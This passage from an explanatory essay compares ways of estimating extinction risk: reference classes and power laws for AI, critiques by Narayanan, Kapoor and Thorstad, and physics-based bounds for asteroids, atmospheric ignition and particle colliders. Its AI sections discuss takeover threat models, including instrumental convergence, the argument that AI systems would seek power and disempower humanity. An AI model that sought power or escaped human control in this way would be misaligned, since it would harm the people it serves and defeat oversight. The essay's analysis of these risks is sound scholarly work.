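The same history gives estimates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on what counts as an invention. Even the lowest estimate mostly reflects the prior. Laplace's rule would give 9% for the same nine categories. Freitas-Groff himself expects estimates from this reference class to be too high, because the formula leaves out everything else we know, including humanity's 200,000 years of survival.

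Past prophecies of doom have failed, so a bare prediction of doom deserves less weight. If a hundred independent prophecies had each had a 10% chance of coming true, humanity would have survived them all with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so prophecies in general can't have been that reliable. If each had had a 0.1% chance, humanity would have survived them all with probability 90%. The record is therefore weak evidence about whether a new technology carries a risk of one in a thousand. It is even weaker evidence about a warning that comes with a specific mechanism, which we can examine directly.

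The record of technologies once expected to cause human extinction is also shorter than people tend to assume. Trains and electricity don't belong in this reference class, although a popular account says both once looked like the end of the world. Victorian doctors feared that rail travel caused madness, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared electrocution by overhead wires, which did kill people, but neither group expected extinction.

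If a prediction of extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it. Survivors will therefore find that every past prediction of extinction failed, whether their world was safe or they were lucky. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that doomsday preachers may, for all we know, be good at predicting extinction. This goes too far, for the reason Thomas gives against the anthropic shadow. Survival is itself evidence of safety, although the failure rate adds nothing to that evidence.

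Warnings of disasters that leave survivors would test forecasters better than warnings of extinction, since people can count both the warnings that came true and the false alarms. A good record on survivable disasters would still be only indirect evidence for a prediction of extinction.

### Mass deaths and powerful organisations

Smaller disasters provide plenty of data, but using it to estimate extinction risk requires an enormous extrapolation. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses terrorism as an example. Researchers recorded the deaths in over 13,000 attacks across fifty years and found a power law, in which attacks become rarer by a constant factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. Extrapolating this pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next fifty years.

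titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, advises against taking the number seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the line would make the result a thousand times smaller or less. The slope also changed over the period, with the exponent varying between 1.5 and 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

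A second extrapolation confirms how fragile the method is. Freitas-Groff also extends a power law to 8 billion deaths for bioterrorism, one of the alleged threats he lists. He gets 1 in 90,000 a year, or about 0.06% over fifty years. This is nearly 200,000 times titotal's figure for all terrorism, which includes bioterrorism. Extrapolations from war deaths have to cover a similar distance between recorded death tolls and extinction.

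There is even less data on AI itself. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and probably fewer than ten. His estimate of the annual chance of 8 billion deaths ranged from zero to 1 in 10,000 depending on which distribution he fitted, and none of the distributions passed a test of fit. His 2.3% figure for product defects is no more reliable. It averages figures that differ by a factor of nearly three billion, from tiny chances of death from a faulty product to the 58.5% of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and a recall is far less severe than extinction.

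Governments and corporations are the closest existing things to agents more capable than any individual. Government spending makes up 44% of the US economy, and governments employ 18% of workers in rich countries. These figures measure how much organisations control, but the analogy with AI requires knowing how often organisations have escaped their members' control. People also run governments and companies, and willingly give them resources. Freitas-Groff took no extinction rate from this class. He considered using the projected loss of 90% of minority languages but rejected it, because much of that loss reflects absorption into larger groups.

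### How far the weights move the result

The two classes that Freitas-Groff trusts most for extinction are also the furthest apart: 6.69% for more capable species and 0.00539% for other alleged threats. If w is the weight on the species class, the combined estimate is

P = w × 6.69% + (1 − w) × 0.00539%

The third column below uses a geometric mean of the odds instead, which averages the two figures on a logarithmic scale.

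| Weight on the species class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.67% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 0.07% | 0.006% |

The species class dominates the arithmetic mean. Someone who wants an estimate below 1 in 10,000 must give that class a weight of less than 1 in 1,400, which means being more than 99.9% sure that the comparison is irrelevant. With equal weights, switching to the geometric mean lowers the estimate by a factor of 17.

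Freitas-Groff's headline averages depend on the same choice. The 4% is the arithmetic mean across his classes and the 0.03% is the geometric mean, so the averaging method alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than a hundred. The arithmetic mean is the better choice if the weights express how likely each class is to be the right guide, because it then works like the formula for model error. The geometric mean makes more sense for several noisy estimates of one quantity, and these classes hardly fit that description.

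Some people call this sort of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side puts forward its favourite class. Freitas-Groff accepts part of the complaint, but replies that comparing classes shows which one someone must rely on to reach a high or a low number, and how strong their other arguments must be. He finds that most of his classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%, yet several current estimates are at least about that high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% for extinction with no stated period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Moving from 4% to 50% requires specific evidence about AI that is 24 times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Moving from 0.03%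 to 50% requires evidence that is about 3,300 times as probable.

### Whether AI has a usable reference class

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

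They accept that no reference class is uniquely correct and treat the problem as a matter of degree. An insurer who switches from one set of past drivers to another might change a risk estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. A country leaving the eurozone is harder to place, though one can compare it with other broken treaties or forced currency changes. Human extinction from AI is far harder to place. In their view, we can't learn from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

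Theory can replace past cases when the system is simple enough. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they can use thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls with size, and can calculate the effects from physics. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions far weaker than the ones behind asteroid models. The estimates also don't address loss of control. Forecasters are left with judgement, which in Narayanan and Kapoor's view only spares them from explaining where their numbers came from. They add that scoring past forecasts can't expose someone who exaggerates rare risks.

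They conclude that a government imposing burdensome rules, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, owes an explanation to the people affected, and that an unexplained number isn't enough. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, or to forecasts that companies and researchers use privately.

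Their criticism of the reference classes is largely right but overstated. Prehistoric extinctions are weak evidence of what happens to less capable species once a far more capable one exists, though they are no evidence of whether superintelligent AI will arrive. Höltgen goes further and denies that the reference class problem is really a problem, because he thinks people construct probabilities rather than discover them. His view supports assigning a probability, but it doesn't make any particular probability trustworthy.

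Forecasters have replied that words are no better than numbers. Terms like "negligible" and "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers, and a series of numerical forecasts can show changes that are missing from headlines. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators still argued that it would not happen. The invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that wars have precedents, whereas human extinction caused by technology has none.

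Stating beliefs as numbers, rather than in phrases like "very unlikely", also makes contradictions between them easier to notice, even when nobody can verify the outcome. A sceptic might put the probability of human extinction from AI at one in a million. The same sceptic might see a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total.

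Governments must set priorities anyway, and their decisions imply a probability even if they decline to state one. Suppose a restriction would do harm equivalent to losing one life in 100,000 and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. A government that rejects it because the harm outweighs the benefit is acting as though the risk were below 1 in 10,000, even if it counts only people now alive. Narayanan and Kapoor have implicit numbers too. They remark that a 15% estimate by Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which puts their threshold for techno-optimism near 1 in 7,000. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which requires at least a rough idea of the risk with and without restrictions.

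A reader points out in a comment under their essay that if nobody knows the risk, a sound policy should hold up whether the risk is high or negligible. Their best answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reason to demand more evidence before banning something, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and it is a weak argument against measures that restrict nobody, such as funding research.

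Analysts can work backwards from the decision they need to make. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) agrees that AI catastrophe has no precedents or close analogies, and asks what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends asking which assumptions matter most, what evidence would change the assessment and which measures work across the plausible range. Either approach needs only a judgement about which side of a threshold the risk lies on, which is easier to defend than a point estimate.

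### Thorstad's criticism of high estimates

If the reference classes support only a few per cent at most, estimates near 50% depend on arguments specific to AI. The best-known argument, called instrumental convergence, is that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is a persistent critic of high estimates of existential risk.

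An incomplete argument can still have a true conclusion. If Thorstad is right, someone who relied on instrumental convergence to raise their estimate from 4% to 50% should move most of the way back to 4%. They have no reason to go to zero, because the species class never depended on that argument. The criticism therefore weakens an estimate of 50% much more than one of 1%.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that critics who say their work will destroy the world offer no standard argument to answer and no single unifying text. A commenter objected that insisting on empirical evidence alone is unreasonable. The commenter has a point, since an argument can change a probability without new data, as a mathematical proof does. But a chain of plausible premises is much weaker than a proof, and if no observation short of catastrophe could test it, nobody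 can find out which premise is wrong.

Thorstad also questions what follows from a high estimate. *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports his warning against "panic and exaggeration" and his advice that people who care about reducing existential risk should stop trying to persuade others that it is high. A calculation shows why. If the risk is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is 4 when r is 20% and 99 when r is 1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the first figure to 4.1 and the second to 99.1. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases because a higher risk makes the reduction larger but shortens the future it protects.

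This result depends on the risk staying constant. Many who worry about AI believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. According to a published *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the "moral mathematics" of existential risk, he broadly assumes this view is false and thinks leading models overstate by many orders of magnitude the value of reducing the risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defends the opposing case, which starts from the possibility of some 10^52 future people.

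Even a small chance of a time of perils can greatly increase the expected gain from reducing risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity will last another 10,000 centuries if it survives this one. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth then adds 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 2 centuries, which is twenty times the gain under constant risk. So Thorstad's calculation can settle how much effort the risk deserves only if we are very confident that the risk will not fall. The calculation also takes the 20% figure for this century as given, so it is not evidence for or against that figure.

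## Risks calculated from physics: asteroids, atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without relying on a disputed reference class. They work out how many asteroids come near Earth's orbit, leave out those they have already found and know will miss, and multiply the rest by the average chance that one hits Earth in a year.

### Counting asteroids

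Telescopes record how bright an asteroid is, and astronomers convert brightness into diameter by assuming how much light the surface reflects. A single diameter estimate may be off by a factor of two, though the total count is more reliable. Astronomers estimate how many asteroids are missing from the catalogue by checking how often a new survey detects ones already listed. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids in the survey are already listed, the catalogue is about 95% complete, with some correction for asteroids whose orbits make them hard to see from Earth.

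In *The Precipice*, Ord gives these figures:

| Diameter | Estimated number | Share found | Impact in an average century | Impact in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 km | 920 | 95% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Over 10 km | about 4 | over 99% | 1 in 1.5 million | below 1 in 150 million |

In the first row, if 920 asteroids produce one impact every 600,000 years, each has roughly a 1 in 550 million chance of hitting Earth in a given year. Surveys have found about 874 of them, and none of those threatens Earth in the next hundred years. The other 46 carry a twentieth of the original risk, or 1 in 120,000 per century. In the second row, "over 99%" is the level of confidence that astronomers haven't missed an asteroid. It can't be a count, because there are only about four.

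From the first row to the second, the diameter rises tenfold and impacts become 250 times rarer, which corresponds to a power law in which frequency is inversely proportional to diameter to the power 2.4. Extrapolating from terrorist attacks to one that kills everyone also relies on a power law, but without any data at the extreme end, whereas asteroid estimates have some. An asteroid about 10 km across struck Mexico 66 million years ago and left a crater, and astronomers can see the few of that size that still come near Earth.

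Ord's figures are still about right. By the end of 2025 astronomers had catalogued about 40,000 near-Earth asteroids, but most of the new ones are small. David Nesvorný and colleagues used a population model in 2024 to estimate that about 830 are larger than 1 km. If 5% of those are still undiscovered, the chance of an impact by an asteroid that size in the next century is about 1 in 130,000. If only 2% are undiscovered, it is about 1 in 330,000. The catalogue is much less complete for smaller asteroids. NASA estimates that about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are larger than 140 m, which is large enough to devastate a region, and surveys have found fewer than half of them.

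The chance that an impact would kill everyone is much harder to estimate. Researchers commonly treat 1 km as the size of asteroid that could threaten civilisation and 10 km as the size that could threaten the species, because dust and soot would block sunlight and crops would fail. In 2018, Baum proposed counting the impact of any asteroid larger than 100 m as potentially catastrophic worldwide, since nobody knows how well modern societies would cope with one.

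Humans might survive a 10 km impact, but researchers disagree about how likely that is. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought it very plausible that humans would be among the species wiped out. His 2003 paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, took an impact rate of 1 in 100 million per year from a 1994 estimate and allowed a factor of ten for the possibility that people survive. That gives an extinction risk of between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million per century. Salotti expects some populations to survive. His estimate of 1 in 300 million per century, divided by Ord's impact rate for an average century, implies that a 10 km impact would cause human extinction at most 1 time in 200. Astronomy can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether enough people could feed themselves through years of cold and darkness.

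Ord puts the overall existential risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in 1 million over the next century. This is the best-supported figure in his table, and the astronomy behind it is excellent, but it also depends partly on one person's judgement of what happens after an impact. The largest asteroids contribute less than 1 in 150 million, so over 99% of the risk must come from smaller asteroids or from comets. If it all came from asteroids between 1 and 10 km across, about one such impact in eight would have to cause an existential catastrophe. That seems high, because on the power law four in five of these asteroids would be less than 2 km across.

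Large eruptions are less predictable than asteroid orbits. Rougier and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an eruption on the scale of Toba occurs once every 60,000 to 6 million years, or between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century. Ord puts the existential risk from such eruptions at 1 in 10,000 per century. At the highest frequency, about 1 in 17 of these eruptions would have to cause an existential catastrophe to match his estimate. At the lowest, the eruption itself would be six times less likely than the catastrophe he attributes to it. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone. Flood basalts, which are lava flows that last hundreds of thousands of years, probably contributed to three of the five major mass extinctions, but they begin only once every 20 to 30 million years.

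### The Palermo scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

News reports about asteroids usually concern one object, and astronomers use the Palermo scale to decide how much attention it deserves. The scale divides the probability that this object hits Earth by the probability that any object of at least the same energy does so in the meantime, then takes the base-ten logarithm:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [P / (f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

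P is the object's impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and E is the impact energy in megatons of TNT. The background frequency, f, is the number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means the object is as likely to hit as a background object of at least that energy is over the same period, and −2 means it is a hundred times less likely.

On 18 February 2025, NASA gave asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 m across, a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032, the highest probability it reached. For an impact energy of about 8 megatons, the annual frequency f is 0.0057, or one impact every 176 years. Over the 7.8 years until the possible impact, the background probability was 0.0057 × 7.8, or about 4.5%. Dividing 3.1% by 4.5% gives 0.7, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is the Palermo value, about −0.16.

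The score depends heavily on the formula for the background probability. The European Space Agency said at the time that an asteroid of this size hits Earth every few thousand years on average. An interval of 2,000 years would have given a background probability of only 0.4% and a score of about +0.9 for 2024 YR4.

Within a week, new observations had cut the probability of an impact from 3.1% to less than 1 in 10,000. The drop didn't mean the earlier estimate was a mistake. As astronomers measured the orbit more precisely, the region through which the asteroid might pass shrank, and Earth took up a growing share of that region until Earth was no longer inside it.

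The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at about 3,700 times Ord's estimate for an undiscovered asteroid larger than 1 km hitting within a century. Its extinction risk was still practically zero, because the probability of extinction given an impact was so small that even a certain impact would not have threatened the species. An 8-megaton explosion from the impact could have destroyed a city, but the Soviet Union set off a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961.

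The Palermo scale accounts for differences in size only indirectly, through the rarity of large impacts. Suppose astronomers found a 10 km asteroid with a 1 in 1 million chance of hitting Earth in 50 years. Its energy would be about 65 million megatons, and the formula gives a background probability of about 1 in 1.2 million over the same period. The asteroid would score +0.07, slightly higher than 2024 YR4, whose impact probability was 31,000 times as high. The scale has no term for deaths, so two objects with the same score could do vastly different amounts of harm.

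### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons had no catalogue from which to estimate the risk of igniting the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

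According to Physics Today, Robert Oppenheimer took the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere to Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the bomb project. They agreed that only further experiments could confirm that it could not. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, estimated that the first bomb would reach neither the temperature nor the pressure needed for ignition, but nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse.

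The best-known calculation is a 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, written a year after the first nuclear test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy the patch would lose as radiation. Even when they deliberately overestimated how readily nitrogen reacts, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only 1.6 times the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary as saying that no bomb then under consideration could reach such temperatures. A bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres might, but then the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would make a chain reaction impossible.

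So the report gives a safety margin but no probability. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they called for more work. In a much older article reprinted as Bethe (2020), Bethe argued separately that nuclear reactions around a bomb would be less frequent than those inside stars, where even the reaction between protons and carbon would take millions of years to use up the Sun's carbon. The two arguments support each other because an error in the calculated radiation losses wouldn't affect the comparison with stars.

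A probability first appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. In her account, as Kent summarises it, Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and calculation showed that it was slightly less. Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Neither number is likely to have come from a calculation. Kent points out that nothing in the 1946 report yields a probability, though as far as he knows Compton never corrected Buck. When Kent asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

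After a physicist revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition. He was probably right, but physicists at the same laboratory made a serious error about another explosion in 1954, even though the field was well understood and lives were at stake. They predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15, about two to four times as much. They had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

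### Colliders and the cosmic-ray argument

Particle colliders drive beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Safety reviews for two of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, covered three ways a collision might destroy the Earth. It might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, that converted ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

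The main empirical argument for safety is that the Earth has survived many similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck it throughout its history. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of them had at least the energy of an LHC collision. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its planned life, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has been through about a billion, and the whole visible universe about 10³¹.

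The Moon's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it first appears. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, any strangelet it creates moves so fast that it would almost certainly break apart before coming to rest. In a collider, the two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive and start absorbing nuclei. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) took this difference seriously in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*

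To close the gap, Dar and colleagues looked for head-on collisions in nature. Cosmic rays occasionally collide in space with nearly equal and opposite momentum. Any slow strangelets made in these collisions would drift into newly forming stars and consume them in explosions resembling supernovae. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if half of them were of a different kind. This limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the ten years it was due to run.

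In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues obtained a much stronger limit on the risk that empty space would decay. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and 2 × 10¹¹ were planned at RHIC. Dividing the planned collisions by the natural ones gives the limit, 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Their strangelet limits, which were based on the survival of the Moon, varied by a factor of 500,000 depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were.

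The limit for the decay of empty space treats our own survival as evidence of safety, without correcting for the fact that only survivors can observe. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the Earth's late formation instead to derive a limit of 10⁻¹² a year for all accelerator disasters. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes the derivation. If planets are destroyed only after they form, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the rate of destruction. The objection is sound for strangelets and black holes but doesn't apply to the decay of empty space, which would stop planets from forming at all. Tegmark and Bostrom had better evidence about strangelets and black holes anyway, because astronomers can see old stars and intact planets.

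Kent also disputed the inference from the risk of natural disasters to the risk from accelerators. In their correction to the safety argument, Tegmark and Bostrom had assumed that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as dangerous as accelerator collisions, but the factor was only 10 on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review.

### Kent's objection to small bounds

In his 2003 paper, Kent asked whether these limits were small enough to be reassuring. He multiplied each by a world population of six billion:

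| Scenario at RHIC, over ten years | Evidence | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangelets, least cautious assumptions | Survival of the Moon | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Strangelets, rapid destruction | Rate of supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Strangelets, destruction over a billion years | Rate of supernovae and brightness of galaxies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
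| Strangelets, most cautious assumptions | Survival of the Moon | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1 in 50 million, and most people ignore risks of that size in daily life. But a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people has an expected toll of 120. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, whatever it might teach us about physics. Anyone who dislikes gambling with large losses should find the small chance of killing everyone at least as bad. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd", but it is the standard way to compare a rare disaster with a common one, and Kent's figure leaves out all future generations. (Applied to Compton's three in a million and a wartime population of about 2.3 billion, it gives some 7,000 expected deaths.)

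Kent stressed that a bound is not an estimate. The supernova rate would look the same if the true risk were zero, and current theory implies that it is zero. The 120 deaths are therefore the harm that the astronomical evidence alone can't rule out, not the harm anyone should expect from RHIC. Dar and colleagues had concluded from the same evidence that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year over that period amounts to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

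Some of those involved in the decision had suggested an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent rejected this test, arguing that nobody would let a factory kill 10,000 people a year just because far more die of natural causes, and that people can deflect asteroids, so even that risk is avoidable. Kent is right that the test shouldn't decide what is acceptable, and regulators in other fields set much stricter limits. The comparison is still useful for showing how large a risk is, as long as it isn't used to justify taking the risk.

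### When the safety argument may be wrong

All these figures assume that the argument behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the weighted average for model error to allow for the chance that it is not. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A is either true or false, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways:

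P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar, this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the total is about 1,000 times the risk in the report. The table shows how the result changes with other numbers.

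| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 9.99% |

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Michelangelo Mangano of CERN spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, the figure used in the second row. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ barely changes the overall risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The last row shows why correcting for error matters much less for moderately high risks.

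Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate may be lower in physics, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about 0.3%. There are also errors that nobody could have spotted at the time. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay.

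Ord and colleagues' argument could also be wrong, as they acknowledge. If there is a 90% chance that people should accept the reported risk of one in a billion and a 10% chance that they should raise it to one in a million, the average is about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the reported risk.

### How far the correction can go

The overall risk now depends on P(X|not A), the risk if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues say that few would dispute that "we really have very little idea" what this is for the LHC. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, which for 6.5 billion people means a risk below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They think assuming this without a substantial argument would be too bold, and conclude that CERN's safety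 report shouldn't be the final word on the LHC's safety.

However, 0.15% is a very high probability for the destruction of the Earth. Finding a mistake in a safety argument removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't create a way for a strangelet to form. Jaffe and colleagues make this point about the limits they calculated. Assuming, for example, that strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei and emerge almost at rest would make the evidence from the Moon irrelevant. But even if true, that assumption wouldn't make strangelets at RHIC any more likely.

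A reasonable starting point for P(X|not A) is therefore the risk someone would have assigned before reading the report. If they learn that its argument fails, they should return roughly to that estimate, unless the mistake itself points to danger. If they had put the chance of a collider destroying the Earth at one in a billion, the mere possibility of a flaw gives them no reason to raise it to one in a million (the fourth row of the table). Model error limits how much an argument can lower a risk estimate, but it usually isn't a reason to raise the estimate above what it was without the argument.

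The starting point still has to be justified. A strangelet disaster would require that strange matter be stable in bulk, that small lumps of it last long enough, that a collision be able to make one, and that the lump be negatively charged, since a positive one would repel nuclei. Physicists have separate reasons for doubting each condition. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of being met and the four were independent, the combined probability would be 1 in 100 million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that the astronomical argument fails, the possibility of error would add 10⁻¹¹ to the probability of disaster, or 0.065 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people.

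The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the four conditions are independent. All four depend on the theory of how quarks interact, which Jaffe and colleagues admit physicists can use only imperfectly for complex predictions, so one misunderstanding could make several conditions more likely at once. Kent adds that the theoretical and astronomical arguments aren't fully independent of each other, because the astronomical one also relies on assumptions about how strangelets behave. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all of these at once, that chance matters far more than the product of many small probabilities.

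Several safety arguments give more assurance when they rely on different physics. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how CERN changed its main argument about black holes. The 2003 safety report relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that small black holes evaporate, which no experiment has directly confirmed. The 2008 review relied mainly on cosmic rays, following work by Steven Giddings and Mangano. Ord and colleagues treat that work as a good model because each argument covers the case where the previous one fails. Small black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago without harming either. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed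 dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

If each of three layers had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The real chance is probably higher because the failures may not be independent. Four of the five members of the 2008 review group worked at CERN, and people who want the same answer may overlook the same mistake. Kent recommended including experts with no stake in the experiment, and Ord and colleagues recommended a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

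Ord and colleagues also had to explain why their reasoning doesn't imply that we shouldn't drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is harmless. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Colliders are different because physicists have described specific mechanisms, however improbable. These mechanisms justify a safety review, but they don't determine the probability of a disaster if the review is mistaken.

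If the catalogue of asteroids above 10 km were useless, the chance of such an impact would still be only that of an average century, roughly 1 in 1.5 million. A 1% chance that the catalogue is useless would therefore contribute a risk of about 1 in 150 million, the same as Ord's upper limit. Nobody has a comparable figure for a collider whose safety argument has failed.

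## Nuclear war and climate change: past frequency and simulated effects

The probability of a nuclear war and the probability that it would cause human extinction are both harder to estimate than the equivalent probabilities for asteroids. Researchers can't catalogue approaching wars as they can asteroids, so they have to estimate the first from history and forecasts. They have to estimate the second from computer models of fire, climate and crops, because the consequences depend on city fires on a scale that scientists have never observed.

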